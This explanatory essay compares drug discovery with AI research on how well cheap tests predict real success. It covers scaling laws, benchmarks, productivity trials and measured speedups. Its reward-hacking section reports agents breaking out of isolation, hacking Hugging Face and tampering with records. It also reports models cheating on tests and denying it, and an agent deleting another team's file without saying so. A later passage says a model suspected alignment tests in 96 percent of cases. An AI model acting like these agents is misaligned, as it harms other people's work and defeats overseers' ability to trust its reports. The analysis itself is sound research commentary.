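The AI-linked drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on signals between immune cells. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with the software company Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug company Takeda now owns it.

In a Phase III trial, Takeda compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it suppresses the immune signal IL-23 (*Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*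 (2026) says that Takeda's Phase III results cover nearly 3,000 people. The FDA has accepted the application for priority review, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects a decision in mid-March 2027.

People disagree about whether this counts as an AI drug. Graham Heap, who leads the program at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers "massively increase the throughput" of the compounds they design and screen. Extrapolations, a website that describes Schrödinger's work, credits a "physics-based computational platform". IntuitionLabs traces the drug to a method called free energy perturbation, which Nimbus and Schrödinger began using around 2016. The method uses the forces between atoms to calculate how changing one part of a molecule would affect how tightly it binds. Unlike modern AI systems, it does not learn from examples.

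The FDA doesn't record whether companies used AI to find a drug, so no official list will settle whether this one counts as AI-designed. But the label matters little to the question of automation, because computers did much of the choosing of which molecules to make, and the result was a much better drug.

The success also doesn't contradict Scannell, because search is valuable when the test is good, and here it was. Researchers already had good evidence that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, and they could see within weeks whether a patient's skin had cleared. They needed a molecule that would block TYK2 but not its close relatives, whose main binding sites look almost identical. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the project will still have taken about eleven years, nearly the same time Insilico expects for rentosertib.

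### Where better predictions would pay most

In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 Perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Bender, Scannell, Shaywitz and others call the evidence of AI's clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited" and ask why AI is visible everywhere in the industry except in its productivity statistics. Because Scannell co-wrote the article, it is not independent support for his earlier views.

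The Perspective models the effect of equivalent improvements in speed, cost or the chance of success at different stages of drug development. Shaywitz reports that the largest gains come from better odds in human trials, especially around Phase II. A simple calculation that adds ten percentage points to Sertkaya and Berger's success rates, one phase at a time, shows part of the reason.

| Phase improved | Old rate | New rate | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I |
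|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 12.5 |
| Phase I | 60% | 70% | 14.6 |
| Phase II | 36% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Phase III | 66% | 76% | 14.4 |

Ten points matter most where the starting rate is lowest. The calculation leaves out cost and time, which the Perspective's model includes.

Most AI work in drug discovery nevertheless goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, called ligands, because researchers have plenty of labeled data for that task. To become a drug, a ligand must also dissolve, reach the right tissue at a high enough dose, avoid affecting other proteins, do no serious harm and help the patient. The Perspective points out that public databases list more than a million known ligands, while marketed drugs number in the thousands. Producing another million ligands with AI could be a major technical achievement without helping any patients.

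Even a model that scores well may have learned the wrong thing. The Perspective's supplement describes a model that learned to tell bitter compounds from others by treating parts of sugar rings as the main sign of bitterness. Natural products often contain sugar rings and are often bitter, so the two were correlated in the data, but the rings didn't explain the taste. According to the Perspective, such biases are common in chemical data and usually much harder to spot.

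The Perspective therefore recommends judging a model by whether it improves decisions in a real project, such as which experiment to run or which drug to abandon. Two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in use, because one may be better at picking the few compounds worth developing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones. An AI company that compares automated researchers by a single benchmark score would have the same problem, though the Perspective doesn't discuss AI research.

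### Crowding and missing biology

Daphne Koller, who contrasted a compiler's quick feedback with the slow feedback from patients, thinks the industry lacks basic knowledge of human disease. Part of her evidence is that companies concentrate on a few targets. In 2024, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in the industry's pipeline. The pipeline had nearly doubled in ten years, while the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply.

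This crowding makes sense for each company. If laboratory tests can't show whether a new target will help patients, a target that has already worked in people is a much safer choice. Zasocitinib has such a target and may do very well. Better molecule design probably encourages crowding by making it easier to beat an existing drug on a known target, though other motives, such as market size, must also play a part.

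Koller also doubts that existing data contain the answers. Researchers have measured hundreds of millions of single cells, but they have studied relatively few cell types and tested relatively few changes to them, so measuring more cells of the same kind would add little knowledge. Protein folding was a much easier problem for AI because proteins fold in similar ways across species and researchers could pool data from all of them, which they can't do for Alzheimer's disease.

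Daphne Koller proposes measuring how human cells respond to changes and building models of particular diseases, without waiting for a complete model of human biology. She has a commercial interest in this approach because her company, insitro, pursues it. If it works, it should raise the Phase II success rate, which molecule design has not done.

Shaywitz thinks better early measurements could help but warns that they are slow to establish. When he worked on them at Merck nearly twenty years ago, he found that teams needed a great deal of checking before they would drop a drug because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept such a measurement in place of the usual trial result is harder still. Researchers have to observe both the early measurement and the eventual outcome in many patients before they know that the measurement predicts the outcome.

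### Results still to come

Supporters of AI drug design can reply that it is too early to judge. Trials take years, so today's results come from older tools. Insilico's software picked TNIK in 2019, before the AI system AlphaFold 2 made accurate protein structures widely available, and Nimbus began even earlier. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, a drug that enters laboratory development now would finish Phase II in about 2034, if the stages ran one after another. Jayatunga and colleagues expected from the start that AI's benefits in later trials would take time to appear, because companies were still investing in ways to find and confirm targets. Jayanth repeats that hope in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a notice on BCG's website.

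This is a fair reply to anyone who says AI has failed in drug discovery, but it gives less support to those who promised speed. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II. They quote two investors who disagree about what comes next. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to transform the industry once it has more data on cells and populations, and wants regulators to move faster. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will mostly help with paperwork and statistics rather than the costly work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

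Rentosertib's Phase III result, due at the end of 2029, will be the first from a large trial of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. One success would show that AI can find a good target, but not that it does so more often than people do. Researchers would need Phase II results from about 95 AI-designed drugs to distinguish a 50 percent success rate from the usual 36 percent with reasonable confidence. Eight have completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' account of the ASCO count.

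## Whether the cheap tests used in AI research predict what matters

Drug companies can predict fairly reliably from laboratory tests whether a molecule will be safe in people, but seldom whether it will be effective. AI companies also depend on cheap tests, using small training runs to choose changes for a large one, benchmarks to compare finished models, and automatic graders to reward models during training. Automated research can go very fast if these tests accurately predict the results that matter, but otherwise it will mostly produce more candidates that pass the tests.

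### From small training runs to large ones

Language models of different sizes behave in a surprisingly regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the training text and the computing power grow. Researchers call an equation for such a curve a scaling law. A simple version is

excess loss = a × C^(−b)

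where C is the training compute and the excess loss is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. The numbers a and b depend on the design and the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales the equation gives a straight line, so a developer can train a few small models, draw the line through them and read off the loss of a model hundreds of times larger. Chan and colleagues count this as evidence that very small experiments can guide large runs. They also warn that such experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, and they think nobody has enough data to settle the question.

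The early scaling laws misled people on one expensive point, how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more text. For a thousand times the compute, the formula from Kaplan's team recommended a model about 150 times larger and only about 6 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that both should grow about 32-fold. They then trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute but only 300 billion tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how long a run takes to reach its full learning rate.

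Researchers have since found a way to carry some training settings from small models to large ones. The best learning rate normally changes as a model gets wider, so a value that suits a small model can ruin a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to rescale a model's starting values and learning rates so that each training step has a similar effect at any width, which keeps the best settings roughly the same. The team found good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, about 170 times larger. The resulting model beat OpenAI's published scores, and the search used 7 percent as much compute as the training run. The method works less well for settings that stop a model from memorizing its data.

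Choosing between two designs is harder than tuning one, because their loss curves can cross as compute grows. Suppose the current design has an excess loss of 1.00 × C^(−0.10), where C = 1 is Hugging Face's standard small test, and a new design has 1.05 × C^(−0.12). The new design's excess loss is 5 percent higher in the small test, so the engineers drop it, but it would have caught up at about 11 times the compute. SmolLM3's final run used roughly 730 times as much compute as the small test. At that size the new design's excess loss is 8 percent lower, and the old design would need 2.3 times the compute to match it. The exponents are invented, but small differences between exponents matter this much whenever the final run is hundreds of times larger than the test.

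A developer can guard against this by testing at several sizes. In runs at 1, 4 and 16 times the size of the standard test, the new design would go from 5 percent worse to slightly better, and the three runs together would use about 3 percent as much compute as the final run. Drug companies can't do this, because results in mice and monkeys don't form a trend that can be extended to people. However, a developer with a thousand candidates doesn't have enough compute for three runs of each. It will probably give the extra runs to the candidates that did well in the first one, which would exclude the new design.

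The benefit of a real improvement can change with model size. An optimizer is the procedure that decides how each training step adjusts the parameters, and most developers have used one called AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with newer optimizers, tuning each with equal care. The best family of optimizers trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a model with 8 billion only 1.1 times as fast. The small test correctly showed that these optimizers help, but the speed gain it measured was four times the gain at 8 billion parameters.

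Small runs understate the value of other ideas. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran small experiments on the main innovations of those years and could account for less than a factor of 10. When they trained at a range of sizes, they found that most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Many of the other innovations helped about equally at every size.

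Small runs seem to predict the value of ordinary improvements fairly well and that of the rare, very valuable ones badly. An automated laboratory that relied on them would make steady progress but might reject an idea as important as the transformer. The evidence for this comes largely from one great success, and nobody knows how many ideas that failed in small runs would have worked in large ones.

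AI systems may eventually be able to replace some of these runs with predictions. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. They cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), which asked 25 experts and a specially trained system which idea in each pair, drawn from published papers, had scored better. On language research the system was right 64.4 percent of the time and the experts 48.9 percent, about the same as guessing. If that holds more widely, experienced researchers' intuition is a weaker test than they think. But the study used benchmark scores as the correct answers, so it didn't test whether the system can predict which ideas work beyond benchmarks.

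### From benchmark scores to useful work

In 2026 Epoch AI, which compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index from benchmarks, also tried a slower test: giving AI models work that its own staff do. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the output by the standards they expect of an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

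*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which covered newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index.

A score of 65 percent also overstates the quality of the work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that a person's work of this standard would be rejected or sent back for revision, and that the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automated laboratory that made this mistake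 would report a false discovery, which only someone who checked the setup would catch.

The models showed similar weaknesses on research tasks in the November round. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. The automated reviewers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* were similarly generous to papers written by AI agents. An AI reviewer that shares the author's blind spots adds little to the author's own opinion, so a company can't get a second test just by asking another copy of the same model.

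Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmark makers often design tests to separate new models from older ones, without comparing either with people. They prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and AI companies sometimes train for the tests. Some benchmarks are also faulty. In October, Epoch's reviewers considered eight benchmarks. They verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information to rate the other four.

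An average can also hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164, while GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics. A company choosing an automated programmer by overall score would have picked the wrong model.

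Tests that measure real work directly can still rank models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and alignment research, which the research firm SemiAnalysis built with 14 partners. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was weak at software engineering. Epoch's graders had put the same model well behind Fable 5.2. Epoch's tasks come from one research organization, while SemiAnalysis chose the fields where it thinks AI will matter most, so both rankings may be right about different kinds of work, and an AI company has to decide which kind it wants.

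The most direct test for automated AI research is whether agents can invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is an early result from a single technique, but agents that do well on coding benchmarks evidently can't be relied on to make discoveries of this size.

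The Remote Labor Index is evidence that benchmark progress is not empty. It gives AI agents 240 real projects across 23 fields that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent, or about 6 projects. Nearly half of the failures were complete but below professional standard, and over a third were incomplete or malformed. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21 percent.

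That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, on work that clients had bought. Drug discovery has no such result, despite its gains in speed. In AI, better scores on cheap tests have led to better work, though with a delay.

The two findings are consistent because predictive validity depends on what a company is comparing. Over several years, nearly every AI system improves on nearly every test, so benchmark scores and useful work rise together and correlate strongly. Among models released in the same month, the correlation can be much lower, as the 17-point gap shows. Researchers choosing between two changes to a model face a similar comparison, because both changes start from the same baseline and their scores differ by a few points at most. Benchmarks can therefore track the overall progress of AI well without reliably showing researchers which change to keep.

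Epoch's method would be a better guide, but people have to read and grade every output, so a company running thousands of experiments a day could use it on very few of them. Drug companies face much the same choice between better tests and faster ones, though a clinical trial takes years and hand grading takes hours or days.

### Training against the test

AI companies also train models on tests, which can make the tests worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the grader has a flaw, some attempts will score well by exploiting it, and training will make those more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the form of Goodhart's law that Reed fears.

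In a serious case in July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents, looking for the answers to the tests, coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

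The security startup Gray Swan began publishing regular measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

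The rates range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a low rate of cheating matters when real improvements are rare. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes to an AI model, 1 in 100 is a real improvement, and the test is perfect except that every cheat passes. An agent that cheats in 4.1 percent of runs will produce 41 false successes and about 10 real ones. The last column of the table gives the share of successes that are real for several models, assuming they cheat as often in research as in Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan did not make this calculation.

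| Model | Runs with cheating | Real improvements among changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.6% |

If reviewers caught nine in ten cheats, the share of results that are real would rise from 19 to 70 percent for an agent like Fable 5.2, but would still be only about 9 percent for one like Grok 4.7. The example is pessimistic, because many cheats would fail or be obvious, and a company would repeat any surprising result before relying on it. But repeating it helps only if the agent doesn't cheat the same way again.

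The low rates at the top of the table show that developers can limit reward hacking. They can't easily show that the remaining cheating is as rare as it looks, because a tester counts only the cheating it recognizes. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A developer could still train against similar tricks it devised itself and end up with a model that avoids familiar kinds of cheating but finds unfamiliar ones.

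Cheating in training may also affect a model's behavior elsewhere. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Drug testing has no close parallel, because a compound that gives a false positive by absorbing light wastes the company's money but doesn't make the next compound worse.

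### Where the test is exact

Mathematics is the opposite case, because a computer can check a proof completely. In a proof checker such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The program rejects an incorrect proof even if a human reader would find it persuasive.

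In Scannell and Bosley's terms, a proof checker has a false positive rate of zero, so every candidate that passes is good, even if only one candidate in a billion is good. An AI company could have its agents submit a billion wrong proofs and lose only computing time. More throughput can only help, and training against the checker can't make it less reliable. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback, with models generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeed.

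On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-made refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computation. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can be made so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition names three choices and is met if at least one of them goes the right way. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method, but OpenAI's AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly. The refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal model at Anthropic had found the core of a similar algorithm without human input ten days before OpenAI's release.

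Nobody had to wait years, as a drug company would, to learn whether these results were right. Old theorems are also becoming easier to verify. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic model produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem in 30 hours.

Even an exact test checks only what someone wrote down. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. OpenAI's AI also produced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed the Lean version in November, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished. Few people have the expertise to check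 a formal statement of that kind.

A true theorem can also be useless in practice. An algorithm that needed 2^(1000n ÷ log₂ n) steps would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because n ÷ log₂ n grows more slowly than n. But trying every combination would be faster until log₂ n exceeded 1,000, and no problem that large could exist in the physical universe. That is an extreme example, and OpenAI's algorithm may be far better. Either way, the proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but an engineer would have to time the algorithm to learn how quickly it runs on a real problem.

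### Which research goals have good tests

Goals in AI research range from ones a computer can check as strictly as a proof to ones that resemble clinical trials. The classification below is an inference from the evidence above.

| Goal | Best available test | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same model with less compute | Compare the outputs and time the run | A proof |
| Train to the same loss with less compute | Runs at several sizes, then a full run | A good laboratory test |
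| Write better code | Automatic checks, then review by maintainers | A laboratory test with known flaws |
| Do better open-ended research | Experts grade the work | A Phase II trial |
| Stay reliable for months | Months of realistic use | A long Phase III trial |
| Behave well when nobody is checking | None that measures it directly | A trial with no agreed way to measure recovery |

A company can measure inference efficiency almost exactly, and training efficiency nearly as well except for ideas that only work at large scale. These goals at the top feed the loop in Forethought's argument, so the loop could continue even if tests of other abilities are poor.

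Goals in the middle of the table need people or the outside world. Reed's example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as people do. He doubts that automated researchers inside a data center could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Customers could supply such problems, and the sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests this kind of progress can be quick.

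Long-term reliability is hard to test largely because it takes many trials and a lot of time. If an agent completes n tasks without a serious failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Enough copies of the agent running in parallel can finish 30,000 ten-minute tasks in an afternoon, but month-long tasks would take a month even with 30,000 copies. A fault that appears only after a year of continuous work takes a year to find. The test tasks must also resemble the ones the agent will later be given, and running more copies can't guarantee that.

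Only parts of alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, can be scored. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, so automation can help where progress on part of the problem is measurable. Researchers can also measure how often systems cheat. But the outcome that matters most is how a very capable system behaves when the stakes are high and it could get away with misbehaving. Nobody can safely stage that situation, so a substitute test has the same weakness as an animal model whose results have never been compared with results in patients.

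Drug researchers can keep patients' expectations from distorting a trial by hiding who gets the placebo. It is harder to hide a test from an AI system. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A company could therefore train its models to score well on every alignment test it has and learn little about how they behave outside those tests. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee each other.

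## How much automation has sped up AI research so far

Flawed benchmarks and cheating agents waste research effort, but AI may still save more than it wastes. There is little direct evidence, and people often confuse three quantities when they discuss it: time per task, research output (how much useful work a person or team produces in a month), and the rate of progress (how quickly the finished AI models improve). One can improve without a gain in the others, as when chemists' output rose 800-fold and the number of new drugs stayed level.

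### Time per task

METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, tested AI coding tools in early 2025 with a randomized controlled trial, the design that drug companies use in Phase III (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

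In one study, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they used AI. They had forecast a 24 percent speedup, and even after finishing they believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown no longer applies. The developers' misjudgment still matters because several of the productivity figures that AI companies publish are based on their employees' own estimates.

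A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

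Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger because the study was missing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they held some tasks back for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

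A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to two hours each and the other six to nine hours each. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 38 percent of the time. If the developer withholds the first four, the trial will record a saving of 10 percent.

The follow-up had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, so they could not easily tell how long either had taken. A drug trial would have similar problems if the patients who expected the most from the drug refused to risk getting a placebo.

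METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and also trials that assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second design would stop developers from picking their tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up. Good controlled evidence on AI tools is therefore getting harder to collect as the tools improve. The trials so far also measured only programming on open-source projects, which is just part of what AI researchers do.

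### Code and research output

AI companies mostly publish figures on code. AI generated 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by fall 2025 and later 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the safety group Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic's share had passed 90 percent by November and that OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labor.

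These figures measure how much the companies use AI. A company could let AI write 90 percent of its code and gain nothing if its engineers spent as long instructing it and checking its code as they used to spend typing. The 2025 trial found something close to that.

Code volume is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

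A rough version of the argument starts with researchers who used to spend half their time coding, on projects that all need coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, finish twice as many projects and produce twice as much code. An eightfold rise is far more than that, so the extra code must be partly replacing other work, for example when researchers test an idea in code instead of thinking it through. In the CES function with equal weights and σ = 1, eight times the code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

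A less optimistic explanation, from a reader of Kwa's post, is that teams can now try more product ideas in code at lower cost but may find good ones about as often as before. Much the same happened with screening robots, and we can't tell from the volume of code which explanation is right. Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

Staff surveys are meant to measure output directly. Anthropic's figure of a fourfold gain in productivity comes from a survey of its own employees, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing virtually nothing about how it ran the survey or how far it believes the result, though it considers staff opinion one of the best measures available. METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier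 staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

In survey results that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both figures can be right. Someone who uses AI to draw a chart in a minute instead of an hour has worked sixty times as fast, but has gained little if the chart wasn't worth an hour of work.

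Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. March 2025 fell during the trial in which AI made developers slower. The trial involved different people and different work, but the mismatch is a good reason to read the other two figures with caution. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

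OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists three outputs: lines of code changed, research experiments, and scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the definitions used here, only the index scores measure progress. The number of experiments is more like the number of compounds a laboratory screens, which indicates little about quality.

Agents still seem weakest on research quality. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from two case studies that agents cannot yet do such research on their own, which fits Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for staff on any task. The paper also notes that automating AI research may not depend on the skills it tested. Companies might get most of the benefit from agents that do well-defined work very fast while people choose the questions.

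### The rate of progress at Google DeepMind

The most direct way to look for a speedup in progress is to score successive models on the same scale and check whether scores rise faster over time. Google DeepMind did this in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components are being automated but humans remain involved.

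Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That 88 percent is compatible with almost any speedup in coding. If those changes took people as long as before and the other 12 percent took no human time, coding would be only about 1.14 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.88). But a change that once took a day and now takes ten minutes of instructing an AI also counts as needing a human. If every change at a company were like that, the figure would be 100 percent, and its programmers would be dozens of times faster.

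Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads DeepMind, gave a rather different impression on November 29. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems now help Google's researchers design and debug models and generate training data, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

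The two statements mostly don't conflict. The October report compares progress with its past trend, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where recent gains came from. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need a growing contribution from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate, so AI could be a major factor in the gains even if they came no faster than before.

A faster release schedule also does not show faster progress. Google released Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between October 13 and November 18, but they are variants that trade speed against depth, not four successive advances.

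The report and Kavukcuoglu seem to disagree about Argon. The report credits compute and investment for Argon's above-trend score, while Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for the Gemini 4 series, which includes Argon. The report deserves more weight, since it rests on a series of scores and Kavukcuoglu was describing his own products to a newspaper. But Google also had some reason to find little acceleration, because this was a safety report, where a large speedup would have counted as a risk.

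### The rate of progress at Anthropic

METR, an outside team, reached a different result at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

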